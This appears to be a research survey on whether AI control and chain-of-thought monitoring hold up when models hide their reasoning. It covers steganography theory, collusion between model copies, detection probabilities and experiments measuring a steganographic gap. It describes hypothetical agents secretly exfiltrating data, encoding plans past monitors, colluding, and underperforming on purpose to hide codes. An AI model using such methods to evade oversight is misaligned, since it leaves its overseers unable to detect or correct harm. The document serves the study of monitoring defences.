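# Whether AI Control Can Work When Models Hide Their Reasoning

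## AI control and what it assumes a monitor can see

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for safeguards to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to give a system aims that its developers and users would endorse. Control researchers start from the possibility that alignment has failed without anyone noticing, and ask which safeguards would still work.

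Most of those protections depend on monitoring, in which a person or program reviews what the model does and raises an alarm or blocks the next action when something looks wrong. Since about the end of 2024, the leading models have been reasoning models, which write a working text, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. The CoT is very useful to a monitor because it often contains plans and motives that the actions alone would not show. But the text isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. If a model could hide its real reasoning in harmless-looking prose, a monitor might read every word and learn nothing useful. How much that would weaken control depends on what the monitor needs to see.

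### Control and alignment

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates an AI's motivations from its options. Alignment works on the motivations, while control works mainly on the options by trying to ensure that harmful plans would fail if the AI pursued them. A bank uses both approaches when it hires honest clerks and also counts the tills.

A developer who wants to release a model needs some argument that it will not cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four such arguments, ranked from easier to harder to make. The easiest is inability; for example, a model that knows nothing about bioweapons cannot build one. Once the model has the knowledge, the developer can argue that supervision would stop it from doing harm (control), that it would reliably choose not to do harm (trustworthiness),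 or that another AI, itself trustworthy, vouches for it (deference). Developers had mostly relied on inability up to October 2025, when Schulz wrote, but growing capabilities were already weakening that argument, which leaves control as the next easiest to make.

Developers can use both alignment and control. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, argues for control as a second line of defence because models still occasionally misbehave despite progress in alignment. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that alignment is not solved and that recent incidents show deployed agents sometimes do things nobody intended.

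### The model and its monitor

In AI control, an untrusted model is a capable model whose good intentions nobody has established, though it may well have them. A trusted monitor is the person, program or model that the developer relies on to report what it sees. It is usually weaker than the model it watches, and developers trust it partly because a weaker model is less likely to be capable of long and careful deception.

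People can do the monitoring when there are few cases, such as in tests before release. Schulz points out that wide deployment produces too much text and leaves too little time for this, so AI monitors have to do most of the reading. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that the company runs over its own internal agents. Automatic checks on the network's internal state come first, then a model reviews the agent's work, then AI investigates further, and finally people respond.

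Practice has also drifted some way from the definition of "trusted". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. A frontier model is not weak, and few people would claim to have established its intentions. In such a case, "trusted" means that the developer has decided to rely on the monitor, whether or not there are good grounds to.

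### Reasoning, actions and activations

A monitor can draw on three kinds of evidence.

When the chain of thought is readable, it is the most informative thing a monitor can see, because it can reveal a plan before the model carries out any of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 joint position paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, made this case and proposed reading the text for signs of an intent to misbehave. It also conceded that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

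A model's actions are the commands it runs, the files it changes, the messages it sends, and the answers it gives. A model must eventually act to cause harm, so it cannot avoid leaving some evidence of this kind. But actions are ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or hiding what it did, and the command is the same in both cases. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only actions did clearly worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

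Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. People cannot interpret these numbers directly, but a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them that accompany a property of interest, such as deception. A probe does not rely on what the model writes, but building one requires knowing what to look for and having examples to train on.

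AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds a fourth item to this list, the messages that AI agents send one another. These resemble the chain of thought in that they are text that AI systems write and use, and that a monitor also reads.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far an overseer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as its developers intended. The definition is deliberately broad, covering honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Monitoring should detect any of these in time to trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The stakes rise with the agent's access and also depend on the setting; the primer's examples of high-stakes settings are critical infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research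 itself. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Guan and colleagues define monitorability more narrowly, in a way that is easier to measure, as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. Monitorability therefore depends on both the agent and the monitor. In their example, a model that reports everything truthfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French, even though the reports contain all the information.

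### What has to be true for a monitor to work

The case for relying on a trusted monitor rests on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the monitor is honest, meaning that it reports evidence of harm when it sees it. This is easy to grant for a simple program or a conscientious human reviewer, but ensuring it for a capable AI model means solving the alignment problem again for the monitor. The abstract of *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, makes this point about agents that approve the actions of other agents.

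The monitor must also understand what it reads well enough to tell a harmful step from an innocent one. Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the share of harmful cases they catch by the share of harmless cases they let pass. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, even though it misses nothing, and a coin toss scores 0.25. A capable monitor is hard to trust, because the usual reason for trusting a monitor is that it is weak. The gap in ability between a trusted monitor and the model it watches could become wide. Carlsmith's central concern about restricting an AI's options is that advanced systems might find strategies that humans could not have come up with.

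The remaining assumption is exposure, meaning that evidence of the harm passes through something the monitor reads. This partly depends on coverage. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list claims that outside evaluators should test at an AI company, and the first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company runs its agents internally. Capability and trust come next on their list, so it is similar to the set of assumptions here. The harder problem is that a monitor may cover every session and still miss the evidence if the reasoning that matters never appears in what it reads.

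Schulz notes that arguments from chain-of-thought monitoring rely on treating the absence of a thought in the text as strong evidence that the model does not have it. This is false as a general rule, since experiments have shown that considerations can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Schulz proposes a two-part argument instead. The first part must show that the model cannot cause the catastrophe without using its written reasoning to keep track of the steps. The second must show that the monitor would catch any written reasoning good enough to do this. If both hold, unwritten thoughts alone would not be enough for the model to cause the catastrophe. This argument is much better than the simple one, but it depends heavily on the monitor's ability to catch such reasoning, and it covers only the routes to catastrophe that need written reasoning. Any other route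 needs its own safety argument.

### Four ways for the text to mislead

When people say that models "hide their reasoning", they can mean at least four things, which call for different responses. A hypothetical case helps distinguish them. An agent is assigned to repair a company's billing software and, while doing so, is arranging to copy the customer records to an outside server.

In encoded reasoning, the text contains the plan in a form the monitor cannot read. The agent's notes seem to be about test files, but the choice and order of the words encode the next step of the copying. If someone reworded the notes but kept their apparent meaning, the agent would lose its place. Schulz distinguishes three forms: drift, where the language of the reasoning gradually moves away from ordinary English; steganography, where a message is hidden inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody suspects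 it is there; and alien reasoning, whose steps people cannot follow. A monitor can at least report drifted text because it looks odd, whereas steganographic text gives it no visible sign to report.

Whether a text counts as encoded depends on the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which the words of worked mathematics problems were put through Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The result is gibberish to a person, but an AI monitor could still work out the answers because the cipher left the numbers and equations unchanged.

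In latent reasoning, a model works out its plan inside the network and never writes it in the text. Every language model does some latent reasoning, since producing even one word takes a full pass through the network's layers. The concern is how much of it a model can do. Some experimental designs feed internal states back into the network in place of written words, which lets a long chain of reasoning run without any text. Researchers call the result neuralese. Schulz also cites work in which models did better on some tasks when they could first write meaningless filler. This is latent reasoning even though the model writes words, because the filler carried no message but gave the network more room to compute.

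Latent reasoning can still be monitored in principle, because probes work on internal states and researchers have built decoders that turn such states back into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, and found that whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor. The tasks were benign, though, and gave the models no reason to conceal anything. Monitorability also depends heavily on how developers build their networks, which outsiders usually cannot see. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of "opaque serial depth", roughly how long a chain of computation a model can run without passing through anything readable. The reports would cover internal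 prototypes as well as released models.

Omitted reasoning is more ordinary. The text is readable and what it says is true, but it leaves out something that mattered. The billing agent writes sensible notes about the repair and never mentions why it picked that server. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured this on difficult medical diagnoses. They gave a model the same case with and without some attribute of the patient, such as sex, and compared how often it reached the correct diagnosis. They then looked only at correct answers that the model gave less than 1% of the time when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. Sex had influenced at least 19% of those answers, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

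A model can need its chain of thought and still leave things out of it. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model might need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down. This is worrying for control, but only up to a point, because a plan with many dependent steps is harder to leave out than a bias towards one diagnosis. The researchers expect monitoring to succeed where the thing to detect takes up a long enough run of the model's reasoning.

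Unfaithful reasoning, finally, is text that gives a wrong account of how the model reached its answer. For example, the billing agent writes that it chose the server for its speed when speed played no part in the choice. Often this is rationalisation, in which the network has already computed an answer and the text gives a plausible justification for it. Sometimes the final answer contradicts the reasoning just above it, as the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. The survey distinguishes this contradiction from the failure to mention a cue that influenced the answer. The distinction is worth keeping, although many writers call both "unfaithful".

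Unfaithfulness may matter least of the four for control, though it sounds like the worst. Schulz argues, as do Guan and colleagues, that a monitor needs to be able to detect the dangerous property but does not need a faithful transcript. A model may pad its reasoning with irrelevant or invented steps, and this does no damage as long as the model cannot plan a catastrophe without the plan showing. Conversely, a text could encode a plan in full detail, and so reflect the model's computation very well for anyone with the key, while a monitor without the key would learn nothing from it.

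### What a code breaks, and why a copy is no cure

Encoded reasoning breaks either the ability assumption or the exposure assumption, depending on the code, but not the honesty assumption. A monitor that reads the billing agent's notes and reports nothing suspicious is telling the truth about what it found. If a stronger reader could work out the code, the monitor was not able enough, and a better monitor would help. If no practical reader could recover the message without a key, the evidence never reached the monitor in a form it could read, and a more intelligent monitor may not help much. (Where the line between these cases falls is a question for the formal theory of steganography.) In both cases, the failure goes unnoticed because the monitor's report on a successful code is the same as its report on an innocent model.

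The obvious remedy is a monitor as capable as the model, but the most capable one available is often a second copy of the model, which may be no more trustworthy than the first. The copy would know whatever the original knows and could probably read whatever it writes. But nobody has established that the original has good intentions, so nobody has established that the copy does either, and a flaw in training that gave one of them harmful aims would have given them to both. The copy might therefore understand a hidden message and not report it. This kind of collusion does not require any prior agreement, because two copies of one model will tend to respond to the same text in the same way.

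Some of the problem remains even without malice, because copies also share blind spots, and an argument that fools one is likely to fool the other. The situation is realistic. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, companies often build their monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. A model from the same family is not an exact copy, though, and how much of the worry carries over to it remains to be tested.

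### Ten steps past a monitor

Suppose that a hypothetical harmful project needs ten steps, that a monitor examines each one, and that catching any one of them ends the project. If the monitor catches each step with probability p, independently of the others, the whole project escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^10.

If the monitor has a 0.3 probability (p) of catching each step independently, a ten-step project escapes with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The monitor misses 70% of steps but still stops about 97% of projects, because the model must avoid detection at every step. Suppose that encoding makes the steps harder to recognise, and p falls to 0.05. The project then escapes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. At that detection rate, a project would need about 70 steps for its chance of escape to fall to 2.8%.

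Even this overstates the monitor's chances, because it still assumes that the monitor's chance of catching the model at each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption is reasonable if the model occasionally slips and writes something incriminating that the monitor may or may not notice, but not if the model writes in a code. If the monitor cannot read the code at step one, it very likely cannot read it at step two, because the same monitor is very likely reading the same code.

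In the extreme case, there is a 0.3 chance that the monitor can read the code and catches the project at once, and a 0.7 chance that it cannot and catches nothing. The probability of detection at any single step is still 0.3, but the project now escapes 70% of the time instead of 2.8%. That rate stays the same for longer projects, even one of a hundred steps.

In an intermediate case, the code works completely against half of all monitors, and the other half catch each step with probability 0.6. The average per step is again 0.3, and the project escapes just over half the time. Because (1 − p)^10 is a convex function of p, a mix of monitors with different catch rates always lets more projects through than a monitor with a constant rate equal to their average.

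A test made up of isolated steps would give all three monitors the same score, 0.3. Telling them apart requires a test that follows whole projects from beginning to end, with the same model and the same monitor throughout.

It also matters when choosing a second monitor. In the earlier case, where the code gets past the monitor 70% of the time, suppose a weak second monitor ignores the reasoning and looks only at actions. If it catches each step with probability 0.1, independently of the code and of its own earlier misses, it would let 35% of projects through on its own, and the two monitors together would let through about 24%. A second monitor that read the same text and also couldn't read the code would leave the figure at 70%.

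## When hidden messages can be detected in theory

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) dates the formal study of hidden messages to 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, usually called Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden, Eve, reads every letter. In Cachin's version of the story, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000), Eve will move them to a high-security prison as soon as she sees any sign of a hidden message. Ordinary encryption would give them away because it produces gibberish, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look like any others.

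In AI control, the untrusted model is Alice and the trusted monitor is Eve. Bob may be another agent, or the same model reading its own chain of thought a moment later. Unlike a codebreaker, Eve doesn't have to read the plan, only to notice that there is one. A monitor might therefore catch a model using a code that the monitor cannot break. The ten-step example above left out this possibility.

### What the warden can work out

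Cachin treated Eve's problem as a statistical test. Suppose Eve knows P_C, the probability distribution over the letters Alice might write when she has nothing to hide. When Alice is hiding messages, her letters follow a different distribution, P_S. Eve reads a letter and must decide which distribution it came from. She can err by raising a false alarm over an innocent letter or by missing a letter that contains a hidden message.

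The security of a hiding method, in Cachin's definition, is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one departs from the other:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log2 [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible letter x, and the result is in bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A method is e-secure if its relative entropy is at most e, and perfectly secure if its relative entropy is zero.

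The limit on Eve follows in a few steps. Whatever rule she uses, it sorts letters into two piles, those she passes and those she stops. Sorting throws away detail, so the relative entropy between the sorted distributions cannot be larger than it was between the letters themselves. Now suppose that Eve never raises a false alarm. She then passes innocent letters with probability 1, and she passes message-bearing letters with a probability equal to her miss rate, m. The relative entropy after sorting is log2(1/m), which cannot exceed e, so

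m ≥ 2^(−e)

If e is 0.1 bits and Eve raises no false alarms, she must miss at least 93% of the letters that carry hidden messages. If she accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent letters, she must still miss at least about 90%.

Her chances of detecting hidden messages improve with more letters. The relative entropies of independent letters add up, so a hundred letters at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits, and the lowest possible miss rate for the whole series falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%.

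That figure is a limit on what Eve could achieve, and she may do much worse. Suppose Alice opens 50% of her letters with the weather when she is innocent and 60% when she is plotting, and the letters don't differ in any other way. The relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per letter. Both kinds of opening turn up in innocent letters, so if Eve tolerates no false alarms, she can never accuse Alice. If she accepts a few, she can count the weather openings. Over 340 letters, which again make about 10 bits, she should expect 170 from an innocent Alice and 204 from a plotting one. If she raises the alarm at 186 or more, she will wrongly accuse an innocent Alice less than 5% of the time and miss a plotting Alice about 2% of the time. Cachin used Stein's lemma, a classical result, to show that for any fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's miss rate is eventually multiplied by about 2^(−e) with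 each further letter.

A model that encodes every step of a long project therefore leaves evidence that builds up, even if no single step looks odd and the monitor never breaks the code. But the calculation assumes that Alice hides something in all of her letters or in none. If only one letter in a hundred carries a message, the relative entropy of the whole bundle is still at most 0.1 bits, and Eve's miss rate cannot go below 93%, however carefully she reads the other ninety-nine. So statistical monitoring is much better suited to catching a model that must hide something constantly than one that needs to do so once.

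Under perfect security, e is zero, so the total stays at zero however many letters the warden reads, and watching for longer doesn't help her. She will stop letters with hidden messages exactly as often as innocent ones, so if she never raises a false alarm, she misses every hidden message. She could do equally well by stopping letters at random without opening them. This is the statistical counterpart of the monitor that cannot read the code at step one or at step one hundred.

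Cachin showed that perfectly secure methods exist for some kinds of innocent message. In the simplest case, innocent messages are strings of random bits. The prisoners can encrypt a hidden message with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message that they use only once. The result is also a string of random bits, so Eve cannot tell it from an innocent message. But as Cachin points out, a sensible warden would not let prisoners send each other random bits. The mathematical results apply in practice only to the extent that they describe innocent messages accurately.

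### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's Eve can carry out any calculation, however long it takes, which no real monitor can do. Hopper and colleagues therefore gave a weaker definition of security, under which a hiding method is secure if no test that runs in a feasible time can tell text with a hidden message from innocent text noticeably better than chance. The distributions of the two kinds of text may differ, as long as finding the difference would take too much computation.

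Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that these functions exist. In the 2009 journal version, they showed that the methods require both one-way functions and the ability to sample innocent messages. Sampling could be awkward for a human spy, but a language model can do it more easily than most senders because its developers trained it to produce ordinary text.

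Von Ahn and Hopper showed in *Public-Key Steganography* that Alice and Bob can exchange hidden messages in public even if they have never met or shared a secret, provided that the warden's computing power is limited. This is impossible if the warden has unlimited computing power. A developer therefore cannot rule out a hidden channel between two agents just by keeping them from sharing a secret in advance.

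These results help answer the earlier question of when a more capable monitor would solve the problem. If the hiding method is computationally secure, no realistic improvement will help a monitor that sees only the text. However, the proofs concern what some sender could do in principle, and experiments are needed to find out whether any current model could do it.

### Why there is no innocent sample

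To detect hidden messages, Eve needs to know what innocent letters look like. In a prison, she might have letters written before the plot to compare against, but there is no similar collection of known-innocent examples for a model's chain of thought.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues), the source of the Rot13 experiment described above, explains why. To assemble a reference sample of innocent reasoning, somebody would first have to establish that the texts contain nothing hidden, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Borrowing a sample from another model doesn't solve the problem. The paper notes that normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and between training procedures. A new model's text may differ from an old model's simply because its training was different.

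In practice, researchers have often asked a language model whether some reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This works only if hidden content looks strange. Anwar and colleagues argue that well-hidden content looks ordinary, and that strange wording may be a harmless leftover from training. They reproduce a passage from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. It is unclear whether the passage's odd wording served any purpose.

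### Comparing readers instead of texts

Their own proposal starts from the observation that people hide messages for a reason. An escape plan, for example, is useless unless Bob acts on it. An auditor can therefore check whether a text helps its intended reader more than it helps an equally able reader who doesn't know the code, instead of judging whether the text looks innocent.

Explaining when hidden messages can be detected requires a notion of information that depends on the reader. By Claude Shannon's standard definition, an encrypted file contains all the information in the original, even though it is useless to someone without the key. Usable information is the part that a particular kind of reader can use. Anwar and colleagues measure it by how much the text improves that reader's score on some task.

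The procedure has three roles. The Sender writes a text, such as a chain of thought. The Receiver is a reader who may know the code; when the worry is about a model's own reasoning, the Receiver is the same model as the Sender. The Sentinel is a trusted model of comparable ability that has not learned the code. An auditor picks a question with a known answer, called the auditing task, and has the Receiver and the Sentinel attempt it with and without the text. For each of them,

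usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

gap = Receiver's usable information − Sentinel's usable information

Dividing by the Receiver's usable information gives a normalised gap, with a maximum of 1:

normalised gap = 1 − (Sentinel's usable information / Receiver's usable information)

Suppose the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 40% to 80%, and the Sentinel's from 40% to 50%. The Receiver gains 40 percentage points and the Sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the Receiver's gain from the text was unavailable to the Sentinel.

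The subtraction stops a reader's prior knowledge from counting as something it got from the text, but it can also hide a real difference between the readers, because a weak Sentinel has more to gain from any text. If the Sentinel had started at 20% and risen to 50%, its gain would have been 30 points and the gap only 10, even though it would still have finished 30 points behind the Receiver.

Cachin's test is a special case of the normalised gap. It applies when the auditing task is to say whether a text carries a hidden message, both kinds of text are equally common, and the Receiver knows the answer for certain after seeing the text. For a Sentinel with unlimited computing power, the gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. The gap is therefore widest when the two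 kinds of text are hardest to tell apart. A perfectly secure method has a distance of zero and so a gap of 1. At a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, the distance is at most 0.19 and the gap is at least 0.81.

The two approaches also differ on which messages are easy to hide. In the classical theory, a short message is usually safer than a long one because it disturbs the text less. The gap instead depends on how useful the message is, regardless of length. A single hidden bit that told an agent whether anybody would check its work could produce a large gap on the right task. A watermark, which a company hides in its model's text so that people can later identify the text's source, would produce no gap because it doesn't help the Receiver with any task that matters. For AI control, it seems better to measure how useful a message is than how much it disturbs the text.

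### Experiments with planted codes

Because current models have only a limited ability to hide their reasoning, Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they planted themselves. The simplest experiment used Rot13 again, but with the numbers spelled out so that the cipher covered them too. A 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. As the Receiver, it saw the original text, while the Sentinel saw a version with some of the words in cipher.

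| Share of words in cipher | Gap with an identical model as Sentinel (points) | Gap with a 3-billion-parameter Sentinel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The measure worked as intended when the Sentinel was an identical model. Plain text raised both readers' accuracy from about 32% to about 91%, so the gap was close to zero. The gap widened steadily as the share of words in cipher rose, until the Sentinel gained nothing. Results were similar on harder exam questions and on a puzzle about tracking coin flips.

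The smaller Sentinel could solve only 15% of the problems by itself, so readable reasoning helped it more than it helped the Receiver. The subtraction therefore gave a gap of minus 19 points at the start. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative, and an auditor who took any gap at or below zero as a clean result would have passed the text.

The choice of question matters as much as the choice of Sentinel. In another version of the experiment, which used the exam questions, the cipher left numbers readable. About half of the texts also contained an inserted sentence in which the model remarked that it was being evaluated. For each text, the Sentinel had to give the right answer to the exam question and say whether the text mentioned evaluation. With every word in cipher, the gap was 2.5 points on the answers and 37 points on the mention of evaluation, where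 the Sentinel gained nothing from the texts. An auditor who asked only about the answers would have concluded that the texts were almost perfectly readable.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained small models to reason about coin flips using code words in place of "heads" and "tails". One model learned two code words, another learned four, and a third learned none. When the four-word model was the Receiver and the model with no code words was the Sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. When the same model was both Receiver and Sentinel, the gap was about zero.

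The number of unfamiliar words did not predict the rest of the results. When the two-word model was the Sentinel, it did not know two of the four-word model's words, and the gap was 0.29. The model with no code also did not know two words when it read the two-word model's reasoning, but the gap was 0.70. It is hard to predict how much a given Sentinel will understand, so an auditor has to measure it.

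In the most ambitious experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a cipher. They then gave it programming problems in which it also had to plant a secret trigger. The auditing task was to recover the trigger from the reasoning. The normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 examples to 1.00 after 6,000 with the larger GPT-5 as Sentinel, and from −0.11 to 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1.

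The 1.00 means less than it appears to. GPT-5 often returned an empty reply when it saw the ciphered text, possibly because its safety training discouraged it from answering. A refusal counts as a failure to understand, so it inflates the gap. The Receiver had also become much worse at the task, recovering 87% of the triggers after 5,000 examples but only 24% after 6,000. Over that last step, its lead over GPT-5 fell from 56 percentage points to 24. The normalised figure rose because GPT-5 no longer recovered any triggers.

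The results for GPT-4.1 are more useful. After 5,000 examples, the ordinary model still recovered 80% of the triggers from a cipher it had not been taught. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may represent text in similar ways, which helps them read one another's codes. GPT-5's refusals make this hard to confirm. If they are right, a developer faces a difficult choice, because the models best able to read a code come from the same family as the one that wrote it and may share its flaws.

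### Can a monitor close the gap?

A gap depends on the Sentinel, so a better Sentinel should shrink it. In the coin-flip puzzle, Anwar and colleagues made the Sentinel reason for longer before answering. The gap narrowed, and the Sentinel's notes showed that it more often worked out what the code words meant.

They also trained a separate model to reword the four-word model's reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for making the Receiver's answers worse. Rewording left the text's value to the Receiver at 51 points but raised its value to the Sentinel from 3.5 points to 48, which cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. A rewording model trained without the reward for reducing the gap left it at 0.91. So the measure can be used to train a model that translates a code into plain language, at least when the code is four words long and a Sentinel is available during training.

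The AI company Anthropic has used a test for encoded reasoning that also relies on rewording. A second model rewords the first model's reasoning, and researchers train one copy of an earlier version of the first model on the original text and another on the reworded text. If the two copies do equally well, this counts as evidence that the original text contained no useful encoded reasoning. Anwar and colleagues doubt that this evidence is strong. They trained models to hide a signal in summaries of loan applications in six ways, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning. Gentle rewording removed only one of the six signals. More aggressive rewording weakened the signals in formatting and wording but left those in meaning almost untouched. It also distorted the facts in about 16% of the summaries the researchers checked, for example by presenting a year's expenses as a month's.

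Equal performance might therefore mean that there was no code or that the code survived the rewording. Unequal performance might mean that the rewording removed a code or that it garbled the facts. The criticism is fair, but the experiment shows only that the test can fail, not how often it would. It used planted signals, which are cleaner than anything a model would be likely to develop by itself, and mathematical reasoning, which leaves less room than a loan summary for choosing what to mention.

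The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The 52-point gap was misleading, because about a third of it came from unfamiliar style and not from hidden code. The Sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style, and it got only 48% of decisions right on that set of coded summaries. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points.

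### A code that anyone can read

Some encodings produce no gap. In another loan experiment, the correct decision in the training data depended on the applicant's nationality. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants, without mentioning nationality. The model then decided each case from the summary alone. An untrained version of the model predicted the decisions from the same summaries just as well, at 88%, because the information was in the tone, which any competent reader can pick up.

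By the researchers' definition, this is encoding but not steganography, which is a sensible distinction for monitoring. But a model can behave badly even when the gap is zero, as this one did by openly discriminating against applicants in its summaries. The gap also may not stay at zero. In the earlier study that inspired this experiment, the model also began with signals that anyone could read, but after much more training it switched to signals that an untrained model could not read as well.

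### Finding a Sentinel, and other limits

The largest practical difficulty is finding a Sentinel as able as the Receiver. If the Sentinel is less able, the gap may be positive even when nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that a competent reader can interpret correctly 69% of the time. A Sentinel that can only give one answer will be right half the time, so there is a gap of 19 points without any code. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels of different strengths. If the gap persists with the strongest, a code becomes a better explanation than a lack of ability.

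A developer's most capable model may have no suitable Sentinel. A copy of the model may well know the code, and the coin-flip models produced gaps of about zero when they acted as their own Sentinels. A weaker model can raise the gap by failing to follow difficult reasoning, or lower it by benefiting more from easy reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues note that an auditor could use one fixed Sentinel, such as a human reader, and call a text steganographic if it contains useful information that people cannot extract. For AI control, the Sentinel could be the monitor the developer relies on. This test would not distinguish a deliberate code from reasoning that is too hard for the monitor to follow, but a developer who wants to know whether the monitor is missing something needs to detect both.

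Measuring the readers' abilities is hard too. The definition uses the best score each reader could achieve, which the experiments mostly estimated by prompting the models. Underestimating the Sentinel creates false alarms, as happened when GPT-5 returned empty replies. Underestimating the Receiver hides real codes, so a Receiver with bad aims has a reason to do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that this would take some precision, because a Receiver that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look odd. It would have to match its score to the Sentinel's, which is difficult if it does not know which Sentinel the auditor is using. This argument is reasonable if the model is guessing, but less reassuring if the model can estimate what a typical monitor would understand.

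Other blind spots would remain even if every measurement were exact. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on those tasks but a clear gap on a task outside the list. Adding tasks never makes the audit worse, and it steadily narrows what a model could hide. An auditor worried about a particular threat, such as the theft of customer records, can at least add a task that tests for it.

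A second proof shows that detection also depends on the circumstances of the audit. A hidden message may be useful only in combination with another fact, such as whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the audit leaves that fact out, even the Receiver gains nothing from the message, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if the message concerns something the Receiver will do only after the audit. When agents have access to the web and to other people's files, an auditor would struggle to reproduce everything that might matter.

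Finally, the gap can reveal only what is in the text, so a model that wrote down none of its harmful reasoning would get the same result as a harmless one. How reliable any test of the text is therefore depends on how much of a dangerous task a model could do without writing out its reasoning.

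## Why hard problems push reasoning into text

Today's models probably cannot do long reasoning without writing some of it down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design that can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce text.

### Layers and tokens

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the model chooses a token.

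A long prompt does not remove this limit. At each layer, the network can use its results from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. If a 100-layer network computes a result at layer 60 while processing one token, it can use that result on later tokens only from layer 61 up. That leaves 40 layers to build on the result, however many tokens follow.

A model can get around this limit by writing a token, because the token goes back in at the first layer and the model can use all 100 layers again. A 100-layer model that answers immediately can do about 100 sequential steps. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do up to 100,000. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, text is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers to earlier ones, so any long enough chain of reasoning must pass through it.

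However, text can carry much less information than the model's internal state. A model with a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens can pass on at most 17 bits with each token it writes, while its internal state for each token consists of thousands of numbers.

### Formal results on written steps

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. AC0 excludes some problems that sound easy, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

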